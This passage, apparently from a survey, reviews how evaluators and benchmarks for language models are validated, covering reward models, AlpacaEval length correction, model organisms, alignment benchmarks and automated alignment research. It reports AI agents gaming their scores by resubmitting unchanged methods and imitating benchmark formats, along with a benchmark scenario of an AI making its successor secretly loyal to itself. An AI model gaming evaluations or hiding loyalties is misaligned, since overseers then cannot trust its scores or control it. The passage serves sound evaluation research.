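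The comparison with the original RewardBench hints at overfitting to that benchmark. Scores on the old and new versions agreed closely for reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, without tuning them to either version. Scores agreed less for other developers' models, and Malik and colleagues read this as a possible sign of "metric capture". Developers selecting their models by RewardBench scores would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary variety, because the outside models differ in many more ways than a series trained with one team's code.

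### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce very slow training. This happens when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of the scores among answers the language model currently tends to write, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

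Suppose a language model writes answer A about half the time, answer B about half the time, and almost never the nonsense answer C. Two reward models score answers on the same scale, from −1 to 1.

| | A | B | C | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model R | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model S | 1 | −0.90 | −1 | 0.9025 |

R and S both rank A above B and B above C, so both have perfect accuracy. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of A in proportion to how far A's score exceeds the average, which is only 0.01 with R and 0.95 with S. The initial push towards A is therefore 95 times stronger with S. The gap is small with R because nearly all of its scale separates B from C, which the language model would almost never write.

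Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. Under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Since the variance depends on the answers the language model writes, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another. This is one possible reason for the mismatched PPO results in RewardBench 2.

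To test the theory, they used ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in PPE, as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth from ArmoRM itself by keeping its ranking but compressing the differences between scores. They then used each proxy to train a small language model, Pythia 2.8B. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

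That contrast comes almost entirely from the compressed copy of ArmoRM. It has an accuracy of 100% and a variance of only 0.111, and training with it was slow, as the theory predicts. Among the other five reward models, variance and accuracy on the model's own answers have a correlation above 0.99, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment confirms that the problem can occur, but not that it's common among reward models developers would use.

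Accuracy still matters. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model's advantage in speed can disappear, because the gold score levels off sooner and may then fall. In best-of-n sampling, only the ranking of answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. When Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most but was too inaccurate to raise the gold score equally well. In the Pythia experiment, a combined measure of variance and accuracy predicted the gold score better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance is also easy to check, since a developer only has to score some of the language model's own answers, without human labels.

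### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

Developers of chat benchmarks often use the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as their validation target. AlpacaEval's original developers knew that its judge favored longer answers but did not correct for this, because human raters in their data preferred them too. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could gain points by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

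Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of winning = model effect + φ · tanh(d) + prompt effect

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preferences for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. Setting d to zero gives the win rate expected if the model's answers were as long as the reference model's. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

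The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. In terms of rank, the typical disagreement fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, so this evidence alone is suggestive at best. Dubois and colleagues also compared three corrections on the same 38 models:

| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation with verbosity | Gain from truncation attack |
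|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The verbosity test strengthens the case for the correction because it doesn't use Arena. It changes the style of the answers directly and shows that the corrected score changes less. The last column shows a weakness that the Arena correlation doesn't reveal. An attacker can cut bad answers down to a few characters, and the regression then attributes their losses to their length. This raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then limited how much the regression could attribute to length, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

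In the corrected ranking, several open models fell, especially those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while GPT-4 and Claude models rose. An older version of GPT-4 rose by 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open developers having exploited the length bias. The ranking would also change this way if the developers' training made answers longer for some other reason.

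Later in 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported that a "null model" giving the same irrelevant response to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.98, which came from real chat models that answered the prompts. A correlation is poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure, which arises when someone optimizes for the benchmark. If the null model had been added to the other 38 models, with AlpacaEval ranking it first and Arena's users ranking it last, the Spearman correlation would still have been about 0.83, which many developers would consider high enough to publish.

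### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

Dubois and colleagues adjusted one known bias and then checked the correlation. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, instead fit a benchmark directly to the ranking it is supposed to predict. They give every question a weight w and calculate a model's score s as the weighted sum of its results. For each pair in which the target ranking prefers model i to model j, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

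log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

which is large when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. Questions that preferred models tend to get right gain weight, and irrelevant ones lose it.

The data covered 4,364 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. The method had several times more weights than models and could easily fit chance patterns in the training data, so the held-out tests are essential. Gutierrez and colleagues fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the Spearman correlations with the target ranking were as follows.

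| Target preference | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

In three of the four cases, the weights transferred well to models much larger than any in the training data, which is good evidence against chance overfitting. However, finding the one task out of 52 that best matches the target is simpler and gives much of the same improvement.

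The names in brackets are reward models, which supplied the target rankings by scoring each model's answers to a sixth benchmark, IFEval. The same reward model defined the target for both the small and the large models, so a weight that captured a quirk of ArmoRM would also have improved the held-out result. This test therefore can't detect target overfitting. The choice of target also matters. In the two helpfulness rows, reweighting worked well with one reward model's helpfulness scores but barely beat a single task with the other's. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark must already have some positive correlation with the target, and they acknowledge that reward models may not capture the variety of human preferences.

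The method also needs a lot of data, typically around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues found groups of as few as 20 models that worked about as well as the full set, but they chose the best groups by their results on the held-out models, which favours groups that did well by chance. They call this an oracle experiment and report that they couldn't pick good groups in advance from the models' family or generation.

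### Building an evaluator from fewer than 100 labels

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite situation, in which a developer has a new application and only a few human ratings. The system prompts a language model to propose grading criteria for the task and turns these into 17 judges. It adds promising metrics from a bank of 48 published ones. A regression then selects about five of these judges and metrics and weights them so that their combination varies as closely as possible with the human ratings.

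Ryan and colleagues measured Kendall correlations with human ratings on held-out data, using two language models to run the judges. The table compares AutoMetrics with a single judge that follows the same instructions as the human raters.

| Task | Single judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Single judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
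| Chat answers | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code edits | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics beat the single judge in nine of ten comparisons, although most of the correlations remained modest. The exception was the travel task with GPT-4o-mini, where the fitted evaluator was no better than random. That task had the least data, with only 72 rated plans. Training used 37 of them, which left at most 35 for testing. On 35 plans, the Kendall correlation for an evaluator whose scores are unrelated to the ratings has a standard error of about 0.12, so the success with Qwen on the same task is uncertain too. MetaMetrics, an earlier method that fits a more flexible regression to existing metrics, did worse on the two smallest data sets, with correlations of −0.21 for product descriptions and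 −0.12 for travel plans.

On the two smallest data sets, judges written for the task did better alone than together with the published metrics. Ryan and colleagues blame spurious correlations, a form of chance overfitting, so AutoMetrics now leaves out the published metrics when a user has fewer than 80 ratings. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. The evaluators also did worse when Ryan and colleagues built them with one language model and ran them with another, which suggests that they are partly fitted to the particular judge model.

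Unlike most such studies, this one also optimized against the new evaluator. Ryan and colleagues built an evaluator for an airline customer-service agent using 25 practice tasks, then let an automatic procedure rewrite the agent's prompts to raise the evaluator's scores. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the procedure used the true success signal. Those two results differ by a single task, so the evaluator appears to have done about as well as the true signal. Rewriting prompts over 2,000 attempts is also much milder optimization than training a model with PPO.

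### Predicting the scores of stronger models

Gutierrez and colleagues' success with larger models seems to conflict with the results in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from its answers to only 50 questions, using the complete results of other models. They tested the methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models.

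When Zhang and colleagues divided the models at random, the methods estimated benchmark scores well. Compared with averaging a model's results on 50 random questions, fitting a regression to the same results reduced the error by 37%, and choosing the best of 10,000 random sets of questions reduced it by 42%. But when the researchers fitted the methods on weaker models and tested them on the strongest, most did no better than the simple average. Errors were larger for new models whose patterns of right and wrong answers differed more from those of earlier models. The random split didn't reveal this because the held-out models resembled the rest.

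The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which uses predictions only to correct the simple average. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a new model gets 80% of the 50 sampled ones right. A regression based on other models' results predicts an average of 78% on the sampled questions and 74% on the other 950, so the sample was probably too easy. The estimate becomes

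0.80 + 0.95 × (0.74 − 0.78) = 0.762

If the other models' results don't help predict the new model's, the two predictions will be about equal and the estimate will stay close to the simple average. AIPW consistently beat the simple average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, later achieved smaller prediction errors than existing methods by choosing informative questions that don't duplicate one another and fitting a regression that also accounts for pairs of answers. Their method needs complete results from enough earlier models, and it performed poorly when there were very few.

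These results conflict with those of Gutierrez and colleagues mostly because the tasks differ. Gutierrez and colleagues only needed to rank the models, so an error that shifted every large model's score equally would not have affected their results, whereas Zhang and colleagues count that error in full. Gutierrez and colleagues also used thousands of answers per model instead of 50. Their baseline, an unweighted benchmark average, predicted the preferences in question poorly, while the simple average of 50 random questions is an unbiased estimate of the score that Zhang and colleagues wanted.

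Gutierrez and colleagues split the models by parameter count, but larger models aren't always better, so the small models in their training data may have included some that ranked above many of the large ones. A closer parallel to the test by Zhang and colleagues would be to fit the weights only on models in the lower part of the preference ranking and then try to rank the top models.

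## Alignment benchmarks and auditing methods

Alignment benchmarks are harder to check than chat benchmarks, which developers can compare with users' stated preferences between models. An alignment benchmark is meant to predict how often a model will deceive people, help with a crime or resist correction in real use. Such behaviour is rare, and successful deception leaves little evidence. If a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, a developer who reads 5,000 conversations has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The developer could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 60 in 100,000.

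Researchers check their evaluators against stand-ins, such as faults they have planted themselves or the opinions of experts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only known risks, typically with fixed prompts. They also warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

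### Faults planted on purpose

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known fault. An auditor who doesn't know the fault then tries to find it by talking to the model or by using tools that read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a tool helps the auditor find planted faults, researchers hope it will also help find faults that nobody planted. But the training that installs a fault can also change the model in other ways that make the fault easier or harder to find.

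In "The Model Organism Lottery" (2026), Szablewski and colleagues trained three harmless quirks into a small language model, using up to seven training recipes for each. The interpretability tools' results depended strongly and unpredictably on the recipe. A tool's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it would find the same quirk in a model trained with a different recipe.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated whether damage from training was the explanation. Two of the 19 organisms they re-examined showed the same quirk 71% of the time, but one still chatted normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, produced quirk-related words more often for the one that chatted normally. Across all 19 organisms, the logit lens's success correlated with scores on MMLU,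 a test of general knowledge (0.76), and with chat quality (0.61). The MMLU correlation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, but the true uncertainty is larger because the organisms share only three quirks.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pando, a set of models that each follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which preserved general abilities better than the original training had, and ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat scores had recovered most, and changes in these validation scores explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. With nine tools, there is a 37% chance of finding at least one relationship at the usual 5% level by luck. But the p-value for the logit lens was far below 0.001, so chance is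 an unlikely explanation.

### What makes an organism realistic

Wang and colleagues propose checking every organism for side effects as well as for the fault itself. Most of their tests compare the organism with its base model, the version from before the fault was installed.

| Requirement | Test | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault depends on its trigger | Rate of the fault with and without the trigger | High with it, low without it |
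| Knowledge survives | MMLU and tests in the relevant field | Same as the base model |
| Chat ability survives | A judge's scores on MT-Bench | Same as the base model |
| Reasoning looks natural | A judge guesses which model wrote a solution | 50% correct |
| Activations look natural | Share of decoded words that relate to the fault | 0% |

The last test averages the difference between the two models' activations over the opening words of 10,000 web passages, then translates that difference into words. If many of those words relate to the fault, a tool could find it even if the tool isn't good enough to find a fault that arose naturally. All 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues list measured how often the fault appeared, but none fully reported the effect on chat ability.

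These requirements can conflict. Earlier researchers had recommended mixing ordinary chat data into the training to remove the telltale activations. Wang and colleagues found that this made the organism's reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. After one such mixture, 11.1% of reasoning samples contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

Their own remedy is to average the weights of the two models:

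W = (1 − q) · W_base + q · W_fault

Setting q = 1 gives the fully trained organism, and q = 0 gives the base model. One organism's age bias appeared as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and dropped below the required rate only at q = 0.6 or lower. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as q fell.

This is a sensible way to limit damage, but the scores improve partly because of how the tests are designed. The tests measure similarity to the base model, so making a model more like the base model will usually raise its scores, and the base model would get full marks for realism. A fault that a model acquires over months of ordinary training may come with many other changes, and nobody knows whether such a model would resemble an earlier version of itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies for realism and that developers could over-optimize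 them.

Their own audits also show that realism doesn't affect detection in one consistent direction. They built 163 medical organisms that gave biased answers about patients of a certain gender, age or race, and counted the bias-related words that a method related to the logit lens produced for each. Higher medical accuracy correlated with more of these words among the race-bias organisms (0.49), while better chat ability correlated with fewer among the gender-bias organisms (−0.40). A researcher therefore can't correct a tool's score by assuming that detection is always harder in damaged organisms.

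Model organisms also give auditors a clean copy of the model, which they may not have in practice. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study by Fornasiere and colleagues of activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles did significantly worse when the researchers had no safe base model to build them from. The researchers tested a worst case, in which the quirks were fully expressed, and left open whether an oracle built from an early checkpoint could audit a later one. Better model organisms wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from the conditions of the audit.

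### Misalignment on request

Researchers can test a misalignment benchmark by instructing a model to pursue bad goals and checking that its misalignment score rises. This method, validation by prompted misalignment, takes less work than training a fault into a model, and a benchmark that fails the test is probably useless. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check in *Alignment Pretraining* for a benchmark of 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

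Passing shows only that the benchmark responds to a large, deliberate change in behaviour. The benchmark may still miss a fault the model has without instructions, or one it hides. A model that has been told to act badly only has to recognize the bad option. In real use, nobody lists the options, and the model may have to notice that an action is harmful.

The distinction matters because Tice and colleagues used the benchmark to measure the effects of training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much text about AI behaving well or badly the training data contained. They wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the benchmark's questions and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

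| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is strong evidence that the models learned more than answers to particular questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so results on the held-back questions can't rule out that the models learned a general preference for the kind of option Claude writes as the aligned one. The evidence that text about misaligned AI does harm is weaker. Random choices would give 50%, so a score of 51% could come from a model with no preference, and the extra text had no effect on the held-back questions.

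After identical further training, the model trained on text about aligned AI still chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. This is a useful result about the benchmark's scenarios, but testing whether it extends to real conduct would require tasks in which the models act instead of choosing between descriptions of actions.

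### Expert opinions of research proposals

For some alignment tasks, researchers can't plant a right answer or prompt for one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the validation target. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

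To check the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Without the filter, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before it. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons and has a standard error of about six points. Among confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68% with discussion, a difference of about one standard error, so the benefit of discussion is uncertain. The full rise from 53% is about 2.4 standard errors, but 68% is the highest of the eight figures in the table, so it is probably somewhat too high.

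Noise in the unfiltered labels is a good reason to filter them. Suppose each proposal pair has a right answer and each researcher independently finds it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% implies that a is about 62%, so even a perfect judge would match the unfiltered labels only about 62% of the time.

The final benchmark keeps pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. No proposal can appear in more than ten pairs. This leaves 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Most pairs compare answers to different questions, so Baig and colleagues often had to estimate human agreement by taking each proposal's score from a different researcher. This gave 77% agreement over 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, it was 83%.

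The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The true interval is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs. If the pairs carried only as much information as 46 independent ones, it would run from 46% to 74%. Choosing the best of many models adds to the problem, since 19 unrelated judges that guessed at random would produce a score of 60% or more about 41% of the time. Fable 5 probably does have some skill, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and a second version of the test showed a similar rise. But the benchmark is too small to rank models. Two judges with true accuracies of 60% and 65% would need about 700 independent pairs for an even chance of a statistically significant difference.

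The lowest score Baig and colleagues reported was about 41%. That model may have been guessing, because a single model's score on 92 pairs has to fall below about 40% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real for these labels. The gap partly reflects a disagreement about the task. The researchers had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models gave this a lot of weight even when they saw the same instructions. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. The comparison also favours the researchers because they had discussed the proposals before settling on their scores.

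### What filtering for agreement leaves out

Filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes hard choices. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about what would work, and 21% to different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. The last two kinds of disagreement are a large part of research judgement, and a benchmark that keeps only confident labels with large score gaps will contain fewer of them.

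For example, suppose 40% of the choices a research manager faces are clear and 60% are close. A judge that gets 90% of the clear choices right and guesses on the others would score 90% on a benchmark filtered to clear choices, but 66% across all the manager's choices. The benchmark would still be useful for rejecting judges that fail on clear choices, as most current models seem to. A future model's high score would be weaker evidence that it can direct research.

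Raters can also agree because they share an outlook. All ten were researchers from two organizations in the same field, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. If people there overrate a fashionable method, filtering for agreement will keep that preference in the labels. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not represent other safety researchers.

Benchmarks that use other definitions of good research judgement reach different conclusions about what models can do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how much computing they needed to reach a human expert's result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared models' proposals with papers published later, and found that models matched the broad directions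 but fell far short on concrete approaches. TasteVal tests how well a model designs and interprets experiments once someone has chosen the problem, and IdeaTaste rewards predicting what a research community will do. A model could excel at either and still choose unimportant safety problems.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

Models may also score higher on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this by collecting the results of dozens of models on ordinary capability tests. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one number, the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that number. Many correlations were high, so a developer could build a larger model and present its higher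 score as progress in safety research, a practice they call "safetywashing".

One objection is that capability can make a model safer. A medical chatbot that knows more will give fewer dangerous answers by mistake, and its users benefit whether or not the improvement came from safety research. The correlation is therefore better evidence about what a research programme has added than about whether a model is safe to use. Capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

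The correlation also depends on which models researchers compare, as it does for translation metrics. If large companies build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety training, a benchmark that measures only the results of that training will still correlate with capability. Noise in a benchmark's scores can also make the correlation low. Suppose a benchmark's underlying correlation with capability is 0.9, but only a quarter of the variance in its scores is real and the rest is noise. The observed correlation would be 0.9 × √0.25, or 0.45. A benchmark that returned random numbers would have an expected correlation of zero, so low correlation with capability can't be developers' only goal.

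Some newer benchmarks, such as MASK, try to separate honesty from knowledge. MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts what the model otherwise appears to believe, so a model with more factual knowledge has no automatic advantage. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety that averages the results of MASK and five other tests into one score from 0 to 100. Averaging lets good calibration on exam questions offset a willingness to answer dangerous questions about viruses, although poor calibration and dangerous answers carry very different risks.

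A more direct approach is to test the same model before and after a safety intervention and check that its general capability hasn't risen.

### Optimizing against a suite of benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made this kind of comparison while optimizing heavily against the benchmarks. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, saw the scores and tried again.

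Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 thus gets 0.5. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. If a method gets 0.5 on two benchmarks and zero on a third, its ordinary average is 0.33 but its geometric mean is zero, so a method can't score well by exploiting one benchmark and neglecting another.

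That protection depends on the benchmarks having different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues therefore required benchmarks for the same failure to differ from each other in at least one of four ways, which were domain, data generation method, scorer and setting (such as single questions or long conversations). This rule is fairly lenient, and all three benchmarks for deception are parts of MASK. The unseen benchmarks, which the agents never knew about, also varied in how much they differed from the ones the agents optimized.

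| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimized | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Power seeking | Two parts of MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Questions on another regulation from PrivaCI-Bench |

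The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,024 tries. The result is most convincing for failures like prompt injection, where the unseen test has a different source and format. Testing on new games from MACHIAVELLI can show that a method didn't memorize the old ones, but the new games would share any flaw in how that benchmark defines power seeking.

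Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, in which one model invents new scenarios, talks to the model under test and scores its worst behaviour. They used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to test, so the selection did not depend on Petri. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length, as did larger models trained with the same methods. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. This contrast is the study's best evidence that using several benchmarks reduces target overfitting. However, both the agents and the Petri auditor were Claude models and could judge good behaviour by similar standards.

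General capability doesn't explain the gains. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten failures, and scores on a mathematics test did so for seven. However, the ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a drop was statistically clear, which with 200 test questions meant more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents' methods all passed this check because each drop was just small enough, but ten drops in ten cases are unlikely to be chance.

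The agents also exploited chance by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a luckier score. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, including 26 of these resubmissions, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another ten attempts built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39. Even without cheating, the winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. This bias also affects the comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas did worse but who each had only one try.

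In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With Sonnet's best solution, the model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This time Petri was the target of the optimization, so it was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being evaluated, since a model can raise its score that way without behaving better elsewhere. They didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

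All of these tests also leave out the product around the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example of two medical services that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two services. In an experiment with 180 conversations, they gave three models the same instructions to help users check the models' answers. One model's score for this rose to the maximum, while another's didn't change.

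## Validating against more than one target

Optimizing for several alignment benchmarks at once gave more general gains than optimizing for one. This is a reason to validate evaluators against several targets too, but an extra target helps only if it exposes errors that the first one misses.

### Challenge sets of known errors

A challenge set tests an evaluator on errors that researchers have chosen in advance. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a challenge set for translation metrics, with 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. Each example has a source text, a reference translation, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric should give the good one a higher score. In one example, the German source makes clear that a manager fired a female baker. The English reference says only "the baker", so a metric that ignores the source cannot tell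 whether "the female baker" or "the male baker" is the correct translation.

For each kind of error, Amrhein and colleagues subtracted a metric's wrong choices from its right ones and divided by the total. A score of 1 means every choice was right, and 0 means half were. They averaged these scores within each of ten categories, and none of the 24 metrics was best in all of them.

The set exposed failures that ordinary ratings would rarely reveal, because good translation systems seldom make the errors it contains. The 2022 version of COMET scored −0.32 on translations into the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. It usually scored the Catalan text higher, even though it had a Spanish reference for comparison.

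Amrhein and colleagues also combined the categories into an ACES-Score, which weights categories such as omission and mistranslation at 5, categories such as untranslated text at 1, and punctuation at 0.1. The table compares the top two metrics by this score. Its last column comes from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), which lists the correlations of 31 metrics with human rankings of English-to-German systems from the same year.

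| Metric | ACES-Score | Average with equal weights | Lowest category | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-BERTScore | 17.28 (1st) | 0.46 (12th) | −0.46 | 0.61 (30th) |
| MetricX variant | 17.17 (2nd) | 0.64 (1st) | 0.38 | 0.97 (2nd) |

KG-BERTScore did worst on untranslated text, where it made the wrong choice about 73% of the time. This failure isn't visible in the total because the category has a low weight. A bad result in one category is a good reason to reject a metric for uses where that error matters, but a high total is weak evidence that the metric is the best choice.

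Challenge sets also miss errors that nobody thought to include, and their labels can be incomplete. SPAN-ACES, a version with marked error locations, labels only the errors that researchers introduced. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that an evaluator therefore loses points for correctly marking any other error.

### Success at a later task

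When translation is one step in a larger process, developers can check whether a metric predicts failures in the next step. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese speaker asking about Jamaican food in Cambridge. If the question is mistranslated as whether Cambridge has "a good meal in Jamaica", a search engine would look for restaurants in the wrong country.

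They began with English inputs that a task model handled correctly. They then machine-translated versions of the same inputs from other languages into English and gave the translations to the same model, so any new failure came from the translation. They used a cut-off chosen on separate data to turn each metric's score into a prediction of success or failure. The table shows the Matthews correlation between these predictions and the outcomes for three tasks.

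| Metric | Database queries | Question answering | Tracking a user's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| COMET, with further training on MQM | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.204 |
| UniTE, another trained metric | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
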